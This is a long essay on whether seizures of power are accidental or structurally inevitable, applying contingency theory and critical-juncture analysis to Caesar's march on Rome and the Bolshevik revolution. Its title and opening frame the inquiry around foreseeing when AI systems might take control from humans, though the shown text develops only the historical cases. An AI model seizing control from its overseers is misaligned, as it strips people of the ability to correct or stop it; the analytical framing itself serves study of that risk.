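# Accident and Structural Cause in Seizures of Power, and Whether an AI's Decisive Chance Could Be Foreseen

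## What it means to call a seizure of power accidental or inevitable

A seizure of power is the sudden taking of control of a state by a person or group, by force or by using a legal office against the order that granted it. Historians have long disagreed about why such seizures succeed. Some attribute them to accidents and single decisions that could easily have gone the other way. Others argue that the old order had decayed so far that somebody would have overthrown it sooner or later, and that it matters little who did. The disagreement also bears on whether people could see the chance coming if AI systems were ever in a position to take control from humans.

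Three events recur in the argument. In 49 BC Julius Caesar marched his army into Italy, which some describe as one general's gamble and others as the last stage in the decay of a republic that could no longer control its generals. In 1917 the Bolsheviks took Petrograd, then the Russian capital. Some accounts credit Vladimir Lenin with pushing a hesitant party to act, while others stress that the government had already lost the support of its soldiers. In January 1933 President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany, which is explained either by a few weeks of intrigue or by the state of a democracy already badly weakened by economic collapse and its own enemies.

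Dowding's *Process Tracing*, a chapter on method in political science, describes two camps. Those who think social and economic structures determine history expect that it would have gone much the same without a Napoleon or a Stalin, while those who study events in detail tend to regard such people as key. The disagreement persists partly because "accidental" and "inevitable" each cover several different claims.

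### Sensitivity to earlier conditions

Scholars usually call accidental events "contingent". Ballinger (2008), in *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, counted eight uses of the word, among them chance, free choice, unpredictability and the everyday sense in which one thing "is contingent on" another. Some of these uses contradict each other. Many writers tie contingency to chance, for instance, while others insist that it has nothing to do with randomness.

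The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem, in *Historical contingency* (1997), treats contingency and necessity as the two ends of one scale. An outcome is contingent to the degree that slightly different initial conditions would have changed it, and necessary to the degree that many different beginnings would still have led to it.

Whether an outcome is necessary or contingent is a separate question from whether chance is involved. A marble dropped anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its resting place is necessary. A marble set on the ridge of a roof rolls down one side or the other depending on a tiny difference in its position, so the side it takes is contingent. Gravity causes both movements, and neither need involve chance. Chance can also lead to a necessary outcome. Someone who bets on roulette every night for years will almost certainly lose money, even though each spin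 is close to pure chance, because nearly every sequence of spins leads to a loss.

*Nature and history* (Bouterse, 2016) makes the same point by comparing possible histories. Even in a deterministic world, where each state of things allows only one successor, histories with almost identical beginnings may diverge, and histories with different beginnings may converge. Both can also happen in a world with real chance. So whether the Roman Republic could have survived is a separate question from whether the laws of nature are deterministic.

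Bouterse counts an alternative as historically possible if nothing in our description of the time and place rules it out. What we know of Rome rules out a Caesar with a wristwatch, but not one who hesitates and goes back. On this definition, it makes sense to talk about slight differences even if the world is deterministic and only what happened could have happened, because our historical knowledge is limited. We know that someone tried to kill Archduke Franz Ferdinand of Austria-Hungary in June 1914, but not the position of every finger on every trigger. What we know fits many slightly different situations, and in some of them he lives.

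So no outcome is necessary or contingent without qualification. Northcott (2026), in *Historical Necessity*, also defines necessity in terms of causal sensitivity, and concludes that it is always relative and belongs to historical explanations, not to history itself. Anyone who calls the First World War inevitable has to specify which earlier conditions may vary, and by how much.

Beardsley (1971), in *Inevitability in History*, gave a narrower analysis that suits struggles for power. He proposed that one event made a later one inevitable if, after the earlier event and because of it, no action open to opponents of the later one would have prevented it. His example was the Tet offensive of 1968, the National Liberation Front's surprise attack on the cities of South Vietnam. To claim that it made the start of American withdrawal inevitable is to claim that no general or politician who wanted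 the troops to stay could have kept them all there. Such claims are strong, since one well-supported example of an action that would have worked refutes them. They also depend on which actions count. A candidate's blunders may make his rival's election inevitable if one considers only votes, but not if one also considers assassination, which is hard to exclude in a contest for control of a state. Beardsley's test also leaves out events that are not actions, so a coup that no opponent could have stopped, but that a heart attack in its leader would have ended, is inevitable on his analysis and contingent on Ben-Menahem's.

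### Triggers and lasting conditions

A trigger is the particular event or decision that sets off an outcome at a particular time. A structural account explains the outcome by lasting conditions, such as armies, classes, institutions and the economy, that would have produced it whichever of many events set it off. The outbreak of war in 1914 is the standard example. *Singular and generic causal assertions* (2009) presents the structural reading, on which the great powers' conflicts of interest were deepening, governments were planning for large-scale war and the arms race was getting worse, so some other incident would have started the war if nobody had shot the Archduke. On that reading, the assassination was a critical part of the path Europe took to war, but other paths would also have led there.

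Dowding illustrates the distinction with a traffic accident. The fourth car in a line hits the third, which hits the second, which hits the first. The damage reached the first car through the cars in between, but the speed of the fourth car explains it.

So a small trigger is poor evidence of contingency, since a small trigger is enough when the underlying conditions are already in place. Lasting conditions are also poor evidence of necessity, because they can persist for generations with no result. Capoccia, in *Critical Junctures*, illustrates this with Thomas Ertman's history of the British Reform Act of 1832, which overhauled elections to Parliament. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed among both the elite and the wider population since the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in periods of economic distress and falling in times of prosperity or national emergency. On Ertman's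 account, reform came through a series of decisions between 1827 and 1835, in which the personal choices of two politicians, Robert Peel and the Duke of Wellington, were central. Other scholars see a long build-up of pressure behind the Act, so the case is disputed. Still, it suggests that a structural account needs more than a list of old grievances. It also needs some sign that other triggers could have produced the same result, such as rival plotters, earlier crises that nearly did so, or pressure that kept growing instead of coming and going.

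### The level of description

Whether an event was inevitable depends on how specifically it is described. Suppose that another crisis would have brought a European war by 1920 if the one in 1914 had not. A European war was then inevitable, but the war that began in the summer of 1914, with those alliances and those generals, was not. In a 2019 university thesis, Bakaiev links how close an event comes to necessity with how specifically it is described.

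A narrowly described outcome can never be more inevitable than a broader one that includes it. Every history in which Caesar makes himself sole ruler of Rome is one in which the Republic falls, but the Republic can also fall without Caesar. If we could inspect a hundred histories that differ slightly from the real one, the Republic might fall in ninety of them and fall to Caesar in thirty. These figures are invented, but the second could never exceed the first.

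Whether a seizure of power counts as inevitable or accidental depends on how broadly the outcome is described, so anyone can win the argument by choosing a convenient description. An outcome as broad as "Rome's constitution changed in the end" was bound to happen, while any event specified to the day and hour is a fluke. The level of description therefore has to be chosen first, to suit the question being asked. Explaining how republics die requires a broad description, while the question of why the Romans got this ruler and not another needs a narrow one.

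Dowding thinks that far too many disputes of this kind treat accounts as rivals when they explain different things. The historian is explaining a single case in all its detail, while the social scientist is explaining a general kind of event. That is probably true of many of these disputes, but it cannot be true of all, because two people can both ask whether any general would have brought the Republic down and still disagree about the answer.

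### Contingency and foreseeability

Foreseeability is how well an observer at the time could have predicted the outcome. People, including respectable authors, easily mistake an unforeseen outcome for an accidental one. The historian J. B. Bury, whom Ballinger discusses, held that the young Napoleon's death by meteorite would have been the purest contingency. Death at the hands of an assassin who detested his policies would not have been, Bury thought, because the assassin's motive would have sprung from the same causes that made Napoleon important. Ballinger traces such judgements to what the observer happens to know. The asteroid that ended the dinosaurs looks like an accident from the ground, but aliens who knew its trajectory would have expected it. In the terms used here, the aliens' knowledge makes the impact more foreseeable but no less contingent, because a slight nudge to the asteroid's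 orbit long before would still have made it miss.

The two properties can therefore occur in any combination.

| | An observer at the time could have predicted it | An observer at the time could not have predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent: a slight earlier difference would have changed it | A woman goes back for her umbrella and misses her train by a minute, as anyone with a watch and a timetable could tell when she left the house | Two strangers share a taxi because a bus has broken down, and later marry |
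| Necessary: it would have come about from many different beginnings | An ice cube left on a kitchen table melts | A balcony falls because its beams have rotted out of sight, and any of the next few parties would have brought it down |

People most often misread cases like that of a balcony with rotten beams, whose fall surprises everyone but is not an accident. A government may be in the same condition if its officers hide their disloyalty, since it will look sound until somebody challenges it. Foreseeability also depends on who is observing and when. A builder who drilled into the beams would have known the balcony was unsafe, but nobody could have known a week ahead that a person would miss a train. Contingent outcomes tend to be harder to foresee, though not always, because the forecaster has to know the earlier conditions very exactly. Judgements of foreseeability made after the event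 are less reliable, because experiments on hindsight have found that people who know the outcome overestimate how predictable it was.

### How to test a claim of accident

Political scientists have tried to make claims of this sort testable, chiefly through the idea of a critical juncture. Capoccia and Kelemen (2007), in *The Study of Critical Junctures*, define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than before or afterwards. The period must be short relative to how long its consequences last, so a decade may count as a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the following year. Analysts also have to name the institution they are studying, because a crisis that remakes a country's party system may leave its form of government unchanged.

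A critical juncture need not end in change. If people seriously considered overturning the old order and narrowly failed to do it, the episode still counts as a critical juncture, a "near miss". An event that finally triggers an outcome after a long build-up is a tipping point rather than a critical juncture, because the outcome had been growing steadily more likely.

Capoccia and Kelemen also offer a rough measure of how critical a juncture was:

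score = (P_after − P_low) / (1 − ln P_after) × ln(T_after / T_juncture)

Here P_low is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, P_after is its probability once the juncture is over, T_juncture is the length of the juncture, T_after is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is higher when the juncture raised the probability a lot, left the outcome nearly certain, or was short compared with the time between its end and the outcome. They do not expect historians to compute the score. It is useful for making explicit what rival accounts already assume, for example that a decision which, years in advance, raised the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 may have been more critical than one which raised it from 0.9 to 0.95 on the last day.

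Dowding doubts that it is worth pinpointing where a juncture begins and ends, and adds that people living through one rarely recognise it. He would rather ask how stable the outcome is when the background conditions change a little, which is close to Ben-Menahem's question.

*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (García-Montoya and Mahoney, 2019) analyses single events rather than periods, and *Critical Event Analysis in Case Study Research* (2023) later sets out the framework in full. A critical event must be both contingent and causally important. An event is contingent if a well-specified theory or set of expectations would not have led one to expect it, which is different from sensitivity. García-Montoya and Mahoney measure contingency as the percentage of possible cases in which the event does not happen. They divide causal importance into necessity, the extent to which the outcome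 would have failed to occur without the event, and sufficiency, the extent to which the event was enough to bring the outcome about. A critical event must score substantially above 50 per cent on at least one of these and substantially above zero on both. The definition excludes surprising events that had no real effect on the outcome, as well as major causes that everyone expected.

An invented case illustrates both tests. A small republic has not paid its army for months. One night a colonel leads his regiment towards the capital, along a road that crosses a drawbridge. The captain on duty has orders to raise the bridge in an emergency. He tries to telephone for confirmation, but a storm has cut the line. He hesitates for an hour and leaves the bridge down. By morning the colonel holds the capital, and twenty years later he still rules.

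Suppose a historian who has read everything estimates that the captain raises the bridge in 80 of 100 slightly different versions of that night. The historian also estimates that the colonel wins lasting power 10 times in 100 if the bridge is up and 60 times in 100 if it is down. Other unpaid officers are plotting too, so the historian puts the chance that the colonel or another officer wins lasting power at 80 in 100 whether the bridge is up or down.

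The night qualifies as a critical juncture for the colonel's rule because it was short, the captain had a real alternative, and his choice mattered far more than any he could have made a year earlier or later. The colonel's chance was 0.2 beforehand (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1). If it was 0.9 once he held the capital, and we compare twelve hours with twenty years, the score is about 6.1. For the broader outcome of rule by some officer, the probability rises only from 0.8 to perhaps 0.95, and the score falls to about 1.4.

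The captain's failure to raise the bridge also qualifies as a critical event for the colonel's rule. Its contingency was 80 per cent. Its necessity was 90 per cent, since the colonel fails in 90 of 100 versions with the bridge up, and its sufficiency was 60 per cent. The colonel's own march was at least as important, but if everyone expected him to try, it was not contingent and so not critical. For rule by some officer, the bridge has a necessity of 20 per cent and a sufficiency of 80. Those figures clear the first threshold and arguably the second, even though the bridge made no difference to whether an officer would rule. García-Montoya and Mahoney do not settle how far above zero counts as "substantially" above zero. If one measures both components as simple shares, as here, a safer check is to add the two percentages and subtract 100. The result is the difference the event made to the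 probability of the outcome, which is 50 points for the colonel's rule and zero for rule by some officer.

### What can discipline a counterfactual

The historian's estimates cannot be based on observation, because they rely on counterfactuals, which are claims about what would have happened had some fact been different. As Dowding remarks, we cannot run the end of the Cold War again. Some methodologists conclude that it makes no sense to speak of the probability of a single past event, which is 1 if the event occurred. Dunning (2017), in *Contingency and Determinism in Research on Critical Junctures*, calls this the "inevitability framework" and answers it with everyday examples. Commanders who review a successful mission care whether it was likely to succeed or merely lucky, and baseball fans know what a lucky double is. These examples show that such judgements are meaningful, but not that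 any given judgement is accurate.

Historians can overstate either inevitability or accident. Capoccia and Kelemen quote Henry Ashby Turner, who objected that reducing history to impersonal causes "lends a spurious air of high probability to what happened". Dunning cites a related warning from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson about arguments that depend on a series of likely steps. If three steps each have a probability of 0.8, all three hold only about half the time. Historians who emphasize close calls can make the opposite mistake. Dowding describes an "honest detective's problem", in which an investigator with a prime suspect stops finding evidence against anyone else. Similarly, a historian who has found one telephone line down may stop looking for the other plotters.

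To limit invention, analysts who use counterfactuals try to change as little as possible, which scholars call the minimal-rewrite rule. They also keep the imagined change close in time to the outcome, since over a long stretch too much else would have changed as well. In the simplest form, they remove one supposedly necessary event and ask whether the outcome would still have happened. Mahoney and Barrenechea, in *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, rank counterfactuals about necessary conditions among the most useful of the kinds they compare.

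Another rule is to prefer options that the people involved considered and narrowly rejected. Capoccia and Kelemen point out that the archives may hold as much about a rejected plan as about the one that went ahead. The rule works better for decisions than for luck, because nobody decided whether a storm would cut the captain's telephone line, a leader would fall ill or someone would miss a train. Claims about such accidents have to rest on the smallness of the change alone, or on comparison.

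Comparing countries is the closest we can come to observing a counterfactual, because what did not happen in one country may have happened in another. Capoccia studied European democracies between the world wars, including some whose governments survived a serious threat from extremists. This gave him better evidence about which decisions had mattered than the collapses alone could have. For such a comparison to work, the countries must have been similar before the crisis began, which is hard to achieve with whole countries. The cases must also be independent, and often they are not. A government that confronts a fascist party after fascists have taken power in neighbouring countries may have learned from what happened there, so its survival is weaker evidence about what its neighbours could have done.

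## Rome: whether the Republic was failing before Caesar marched

The Roman Republic had no king and no written constitution. Each year the citizens, voting in assemblies, elected two consuls to head the government and ten tribunes who could veto public business. The Senate, a council of mostly former office-holders, advised them and in practice ran much of the state. By the first century BC Rome ruled most of the Mediterranean, which it governed by sending senators to the provinces, often with armies, for limited terms.

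The claim that the Republic was already failing before 49 BC depends on repeated openings, meaning that the same lasting conditions kept producing chances to seize power. If they did, someone else would have ended the Republic had Caesar been stopped, since even a modest chance of success adds up over enough attempts. Otherwise, the decisions of a few men in the winter of 50–49 BC matter a great deal.

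### The crisis of 50–49 BC

Between 58 and 50 BC Caesar conquered Gaul, roughly modern France and Belgium. Strauss (2022) points out in *Colossus* that in those years he also raised an army of his own, made a fortune and acquired many dependants, which was what worried his opponents in Rome. His command had a fixed term. Historians still dispute the legal date it ended, but everyone in Roman politics knew roughly when that would be.

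The fullest ancient narrative of what followed is *Civil Wars* by Appian, a Greek historian who wrote about two centuries later. According to Appian, Caesar feared becoming a private citizen at the mercy of his enemies. He wanted to go straight from his command to a second consulship, and friendly tribunes carried a law that let him stand for election without coming to Rome. He then asked the Senate to prolong his command until the election, but the consul Marcellus blocked the request in 51 BC. Caesar therefore faced a closing window, an opportunity that would soon lapse and not return. He would never again be as strong as he was with the Gallic army behind him, and someone who expects to grow weaker has a reason to act early.

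Caesar's rival was Pompey, the conqueror of the East and once his ally and son-in-law, who held provinces and an army of his own while staying near Rome. In 50 BC a new consul, Claudius Marcellus, a cousin of the previous one, proposed sending a successor to Gaul. Appian reports that Caesar had already paid the other consul 1,500 talents to stay neutral, and had paid still more to a tribune named Curio, who was deep in debt. Curio praised Marcellus's motion and added the condition that Pompey give up his provinces and army as well. Appian thought this was a manoeuvre, because Curio knew that Pompey would refuse. Plutarch, in *Life of Caesar, 30*, grants that Caesar's terms had "a striking semblance of fairness". Both writers describe the crowd showering Curio with flowers.

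Late in the year, Marcellus had the Senate vote separately on Caesar and Pompey, and the majority wanted to replace Caesar and leave Pompey in command. Curio then asked whether both men should disarm, and the senators voted 370 to 22 in favor. One modern editor thought Appian's text was garbled at this point, but Plutarch also gives 22 votes against in *Life of Pompey, 58*. Marcellus dismissed the meeting with the words "Enjoy your victory and have Cæsar for a master."

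Then a false rumour spread that Caesar had crossed the Alps and was marching on the city. When Curio stopped the Senate from acting on it, Marcellus, on his own authority as consul, went out to Pompey, handed him a sword and ordered him to lead the troops in Italy against Caesar. Two of the legions had recently served under Caesar, because the Senate had asked Pompey and Caesar for one legion each to defend Syria, and Pompey had supplied his by recalling one he had lent to Caesar.

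Caesar was at Ravenna, the last town in his province before Italy proper, with 5,000 infantry and 300 cavalry. Curio urged him to bring up his whole army and march. Caesar instead offered to hand over everything except two legions and the provinces nearest Italy, which he would keep until his election as consul. Appian says that Pompey was satisfied with this but that the consuls refused. Caesar then sent a letter, which Curio delivered to the new consuls on 1 January 49 BC. In it he promised to disarm if Pompey did, and otherwise to come quickly to avenge his country's wrongs and his own.

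Most senators took Caesar's letter as a declaration of war. Cassius Dio (*Roman History*, 41.2) records that all but two of those who voted now wanted Caesar to disarm, while nobody asked Pompey to, since he had troops in the suburbs. On 7 January the Senate passed its "final decree", an emergency call for the magistrates to protect the state. Two tribunes who supported Caesar, including Mark Antony, escaped to him in a hired carriage, disguised as slaves. Caesar showed them to the one legion he had with him and crossed the Rubicon, the small river that marked the boundary of Italy.

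The war of January 49 BC looks highly contingent if counterfactuals should rest on options people seriously considered. A large majority of the Senate had voted for mutual disarmament, and Pompey had apparently accepted a different compromise a few weeks later. Few counterfactuals in ancient history have better support. But the vote is also evidence that the Republic was unhealthy. Nobody could make either general obey it, one consul ignored it, and within weeks the Senate voted almost unanimously the other way with soldiers nearby. War at that moment seems to have been avoidable, but it is much less clear that anyone could have avoided the standoff between two generals whom the Senate could not disarm.

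The crisis also shows that people can foresee when a seizure of power may be attempted without foreseeing whether it will succeed. The approximate date of the collision was public knowledge, but Pompey misjudged the loyalty of Caesar's army, which decided the outcome. The men he sent to fetch the two legions told him that Caesar's soldiers were worn out and would change sides once they had crossed the Alps. Appian suspected ignorance or bribery. Pompey believed his men and made no serious preparations, although the soldiers were devoted to Caesar, partly because he paid them lavishly.

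### The case that the system was already failing

Ronald Syme's *The Roman Revolution* (1939), the most famous modern book on the subject, covers the struggle for power from 60 BC through the rule of Augustus. Syme saw the Republic's institutions as mostly a façade over competition among leaders backed by followers and armies. He described how a new governing group, drawn largely from the towns of Italy, displaced the old nobility in the service of Augustus, the last of the warlords. On this view it is unsurprising that a single winner emerged, though Syme did not argue that it had to be any particular man. The historian Arnaldo Momigliano objected early on that the book started too late, and that nobody could understand the period without going back to the dictator Sulla, a generation before 60 BC.

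Peter Brunt gave more weight to ordinary Romans. According to Santangelo's summary in *The Crisis of the Roman Republic*, Brunt held that the bond between Senate and people wore away because the Senate kept failing to deal with problems that the empire's growth had created or worsened. People became more willing to back a strong man, while a few commanders became determined to assert a new kind of power. Brunt suspected that hunger lay behind the street violence of the 50s BC more often than the sources show. If he was right, any ambitious commander, not only Caesar, could have won followers by offering food, land or pay.

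The German historian Christian Meier examined the usual explanations for the Republic's fall and was surprised that it had lasted so long. *Res publica amissa* (Meier 2020), a translation of the introduction he wrote in 1980 for a new edition of his 1966 book, describes the period as a "crisis without alternative", meaning that no group had enough power and a firm enough shared conviction to build a new order. Many Romans were discontented, but they were too weak and divided to form such a group, and those satisfied with the existing order were too strong. Athens had once rebuilt its whole political order to give power to the socially weak, but Romans never debated who should rule.

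Meier's argument is roughly that the empire created large tasks, such as fighting distant wars and relieving food shortages, which gave ambitious men reasons to ask for large powers. The senatorial majority resisted each time in the name of tradition, so men like Pompey and Caesar had to build up power outside the Senate and against it to get their way. Each defeat left the Senate weaker and more rigid for the next confrontation. Other problems also reinforced themselves. Corruption, for instance, made political careers more expensive, and the courts set up to punish it created more people worth bribing. Hardly anyone wanted to abolish the Republic, but politicians damaged it as a side effect of pursuing the same careers and interests as their grandfathers had.

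This structural account leaves considerable room for accident. Meier writes that every detail of these conflicts was contingent, and that the Republic was in no way bound to collapse through Caesar or from 49 BC. But he thinks the pattern of confrontation was not contingent, and that monarchy was bound to be the only way out anyone could eventually find. The weak point in his argument is the claim that Rome had no alternatives. The historian Harriet Flower sees the Republic's last century as a contest between sharply opposed political programmes, with Sulla as a radical reformer whose strategy lost. If she is right, Rome had alternatives and they failed, so the outcome looks more like a series of defeats than a trap.

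### The case that civil war broke a working Republic

Erich Gruen challenged this view in *The Last Generation of the Roman Republic* (1974). He studied institutions, the army and the plebs as well as the leading men, and found far more continuity than collapse. Sulla's reforms largely lasted, and nobles went on winning elections. On Gruen's account, the system was viable until well into the 50s BC, and the civil war that began in 49 damaged it beyond repair. He later acknowledged that the endurance of American institutions through the turmoil of the late 1960s and early 1970s had influenced his view of Rome.

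Critics replied that Gruen had described how well the Republic worked without explaining why it fell. Michael Crawford called the book "Hamlet without the Prince". Meier admired it but objected, more precisely, that the nobles' continued success in consular elections is evidence of their electoral chances, and little evidence of how much a consul could still do. The events of 50 BC give this some support, because the consul Marcellus could give Pompey a sword but not a reliable army. Gruen's defenders can reply that states can survive for a long time with corruption and weak officials, as Meier himself concedes.

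Morstein-Marx (2021), in *Julius Caesar and the Roman People*, restates the case against inevitability at much greater length. He starts from the premise that the Republic was never simply an oligarchy. He counts more than thirty occasions between 140 and 50 BC on which the assemblies passed popular laws against a strong consensus in the Senate, and about two-thirds of these laws concerned political rights or limits on the Senate's power rather than handouts. He also holds that historians should distrust narratives shaped by knowledge of the ending. On his reading, Caesar was an unusually successful republican politician, and opponents such as the senator Cato wrecked the state by refusing to accept that he had won. He argues that the Senate's final decree did more than the crossing of the Rubicon to turn the quarrel into a military one, and that people at the time were unsure whether they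 were even at war until Pompey sailed from Italy in mid-March. Fallon, reviewing the book for the charity Classics for All, concluded that the civil war caused the Republic's fall, not the reverse.

The thirty laws, however, can support either view. They show citizens using their votes to overrule a governing class, as one would expect in a working republic. But some of them reassigned the command of major wars, and Meier argues, about Pompey, that the assemblies could give a man enormous power without giving anyone a way to fit that power back into the ordinary system. Popular votes therefore helped give Rome generals whom the Senate could not control.

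Strauss accepts much of Morstein-Marx's argument, including that Rome was not fated to become a monarchy and that its elite could have stopped Caesar. But he thinks the elite could not have kept things as they were, because a narrow group of families from in and around one city could not go on running an empire. An enlarged Senate with many more Italians and provincials might have governed through some kind of executive committee. Strauss therefore regards the end of the old oligarchy as close to inevitable, a broader outcome than Caesar's dictatorship or rule by emperors. Much of his disagreement with Morstein-Marx is about which of these outcomes needs explaining.

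### Sulla had marched on Rome before

In 88 BC a tribune had the assembly transfer the command of a war in the East from the consul Sulla to his rival Marius. Sulla led his army against Rome. Nearly all his senior officers are said to have deserted him, but the soldiers followed, and he took the city. Marius and his ally Cinna captured it the next year. Sulla came back from the East, won a civil war, and took Rome again in 82 BC. He had hundreds of his enemies killed and made himself dictator to rebuild the constitution in the Senate's favour.

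The marches on Rome in the 80s BC are the best evidence that openings to seize power recurred. Legends aside, no Roman general had marched on the city in the previous four centuries, and then it happened three times in seven years. In both 88 and 49 BC, a commander faced losing his army by political decision, and the army preferred its commander to the government. Whatever made that possible was not specific to Caesar or to his quarrel with Cato.

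But Sulla resigned, and the Republic went on for another thirty years. In that time the government's forces defeated Lepidus, a former consul who marched on Rome in 77 BC, and destroyed the rebel Catiline's army in 62. The same year, Pompey landed in Italy with his victorious army from the East and sent his men home. Gruen can fairly cite these as cases in which the system held or its most powerful general chose not to break it. So Sulla's march supports the claim that generals would keep getting chances to take the city, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that one of them would eventually abolish the Republic for good, because the only man who had the chance to do so before Caesar gave it up.

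The repeated openings for seizing power may also not have been independent of one another. Some forty years after his book on the subject, Gruen argued that the Social War of 91–88 BC, in which Rome fought its own Italian allies, had shown a generation of Romans what political violence could achieve on a military scale. If so, the later openings were partly copies of an earlier one. Their repetition is then weaker evidence of lasting conditions, since a single bad decade might have taught Romans the method. Any accidental element in the Republic's fall would date from some forty years before Caesar marched.

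### Caesar nearly lost at Dyrrhachium

Caesar overran Italy in weeks, and Pompey withdrew across the Adriatic to gather an army. In the summer of 48 BC, near Dyrrhachium in modern Albania, Caesar tried to pen in Pompey's larger force behind a long line of fortifications. Pompey broke through, and Caesar lost about a thousand men in a failed counter-attack. Pompey did not press the pursuit. Caesar reportedly said that the enemy would have won the war that day if their commander had known how to win. A few weeks later he destroyed Pompey's army at Pharsalus in Greece.

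A small change in one afternoon's fighting could therefore have ended Caesar's career, so his dictatorship depended heavily on chance. That does not directly show whether the Republic was failing, because Pompey would have won instead. The substitution test can be applied here by considering whether someone else would have done much the same if the leading person had been absent. Appian describes Pompey after his third consulship, in 52 BC, as supervisor, ruler and "all-in-all in Rome", and Curio told the Senate that Pompey would never lay down his command if he did not do so while he still feared Caesar. Cicero, who eventually joined Pompey's side, complained in a private letter of 49 BC that Pompey had long wanted to act like Sulla.

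But Pompey gave up his army in 62 BC when he could have kept it, and Meier doubts that he ever wanted to oppose the Senate. Had he defeated Caesar, he might have purged his enemies and retired, as Sulla did, or become a first citizen who dominated a Senate that still mattered. Neither outcome would have restored the Republic of 60 BC, but both would have preserved more of it than Caesar did, and a state that had survived one Sulla might have survived another. Dyrrhachium settles a good deal about Caesar, but whether the Republic would have fallen without him depends on Pompey's character, which remains uncertain.

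### Killing Caesar did not restore the Republic

By early 44 BC Caesar had suspended normal elections and become the first Roman to take the title of dictator for life. On 15 March a conspiracy of some sixty senators killed him at a meeting of the Senate. They expected the Republic to resume, but about fifteen years of intermittent civil war followed. By the end, Caesar's great-nephew and heir Octavian, later called Augustus, ruled alone while keeping the outward forms of the Republic.

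Caesar's assassination is the closest thing in this story to an experiment. The conspirators removed the man many held responsible for the Republic's failure and left almost everything else in place, and the outcome was still one-man rule. Several candidates to replace him appeared at once. Antony, his fellow consul, tried to take over his following. In August 43 BC Octavian, aged nineteen, marched on Rome with an army and extorted a consulship. That November he, Antony and another Caesarian general, Lepidus, took joint dictatorial powers. This is about as direct as evidence from ancient history gets for the claim that if Caesar had been stopped, someone else would have become sole ruler.

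By the time the conspirators killed Caesar in 44 BC, the previous five years had changed the conditions that would decide whether the Republic could recover without him. Pompey and Cato were dead, along with much of the leadership that might have run a restored Republic. Caesar had filled the Senate with his own supporters. Tens of thousands of his veterans had received or expected land, and they stood to lose it if his acts were annulled. Strauss, following Morstein-Marx, calls war an accelerant that makes previously inconceivable changes seem inevitable. If that is right, the failure of 44 BC shows that civil war had made the Republic very hard to revive, as Gruen maintained, but not that the Republic was beyond saving in 50 BC, when 370 senators voted for peace.

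Even as a test of 44 BC it is imperfect. Octavian was hardly an independent substitute, because he inherited Caesar's name, much of his money and the goodwill of his soldiers. Without the will he would have been an obscure teenager. The assassins also planned badly. They let Antony live, and Strauss calls them incompetent at carrying through the coup. The Senate was also unlucky. Its armies beat Antony in northern Italy in April 43 BC, but both consuls died in the campaign and their troops ended up with Octavian. If either consul had survived, the Senate might have kept its own army for longer.

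The objection about dates is weaker against Meier's account than it looks, because he says that Augustus could create an alternative to the Republic only at the very end, after long civil wars had shifted the balance of power far enough. But this means he agrees with Gruen that the wars did much to end the Republic. They still disagree over whether Rome would have had such wars anyway, and neither the events of 44 BC nor Dyrrhachium can settle that, since both came after the war had begun.

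A better test is to suppose that Caesar had come home in peace in 49 BC. Strauss thinks he would have won his second consulship and then asked for another great command in the East, against Dacia and Parthia, the war he was about to begin when he died. There he would have gained more wealth, soldiers and adulation. That command too would have had to end one day, and Caesar would then have had a larger army than before. Morstein-Marx would answer that a politician who got what he wanted lawfully had no reason to overturn the law, and Pompey's return in 62 BC is a real precedent for a general who went home quietly. Still, the record from 88 BC onwards makes it likely that some commander would have turned an army on the city within another generation. It is much harder to say whether that commander would have kept power, as Augustus did, or given it up, as Sulla did, and the answer may well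 have depended on who he was.

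## Russia: whether anyone could have replaced Lenin

Several generals could have marched on Rome in Caesar's place, but the Bolshevik Party in 1917 had no other leader of Lenin's standing. Twice that year he had to overcome senior colleagues' resistance to get the party to do what he wanted. So if the absence of any one person would have changed the outcome, it was probably Lenin's.

Strikes and a mutiny in the Petrograd garrison brought down Tsar Nicholas II at the end of February. (Dates here follow the calendar Russia then used, which was thirteen days behind the Western one.) Two bodies shared the remaining authority. Liberal politicians from the Tsar's parliament formed a Provisional Government, which was to rule until an elected Constituent Assembly could write a constitution. Delegates from factories and regiments formed the Petrograd Soviet, or council, which told soldiers to obey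 the government's military orders only when they did not conflict with its own. The Soviet's leaders came mostly from two other socialist parties. The Mensheviks were Marxists like the Bolsheviks but more cautious, and the Socialist Revolutionaries drew their support mainly from peasants. Both parties preferred supervising the liberals to governing.

### Plekhanov's argument and Hook's reply

Georgi Plekhanov, the founder of Russian Marxism, argued in an 1898 essay that when a leader is lost, someone else takes his place. He imagined a falling brick killing Robespierre, the dominant figure of the French Revolution's most radical phase, in January 1793. Plekhanov thought a less able man would have replaced Robespierre, and that his party would still have lost power, perhaps a few months sooner or later than it did, because its supporters were unprepared to govern for long.

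Plekhanov said the same of Napoleon. By 1799 the French middle classes wanted a general who would restore order, and politicians had discussed Moreau, MacDonald and Bernadotte before Bonaparte. If a bullet had killed Bonaparte three years earlier, one of the others would probably have taken the job. Plekhanov thought an optical illusion hides this from us. Once Napoleon held the post, his rivals had no chance to show what they could do in it, so we credit him personally with the strength of the demand that raised him to power.

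Plekhanov accepted that individuals matter. Louis XV's mistress, Madame de Pompadour, kept an incompetent general in command during the Seven Years' War, which made a French defeat more likely. But the king's weakness for women mattered only because he was king, and the same weakness in his cook would have had no historical significance. Shaw (1988), in *Plekhanov on the role of the individual in history*, found the essay more insightful on how much individuals can explain than on free will.

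The argument is weaker than it sounds, because Plekhanov treats very different outcomes as the same. The general he puts in Napoleon's place might have been more peaceful, might not have roused all Europe against himself, and might have died in his palace instead of in exile. In that case the Bourbon kings would never have returned. Plekhanov thinks France's internal life would have differed little. Even if he is right, a more peaceful general would have made a large difference to the Spaniards and Russians whose countries Napoleon invaded.

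The American philosopher Sidney Hook made Lenin his chief counterexample in *The Hero in History* (1943). The book distinguishes the "eventful" person, who happens to stand at a turning point, from the "event-making" person, whose own abilities help to create it. The Spectator's review, *Analysis of the Hero* (1945), gives the emperor Constantine as an example of an eventful man, since his conversion to Christianity had vast effects but took no heroic qualities. Columbus had such qualities, yet others would have reached America without him. Hook thought Lenin was one of the rare event-making people. He thought the February revolution was inevitable but the October one depended on Lenin's personality and actions.

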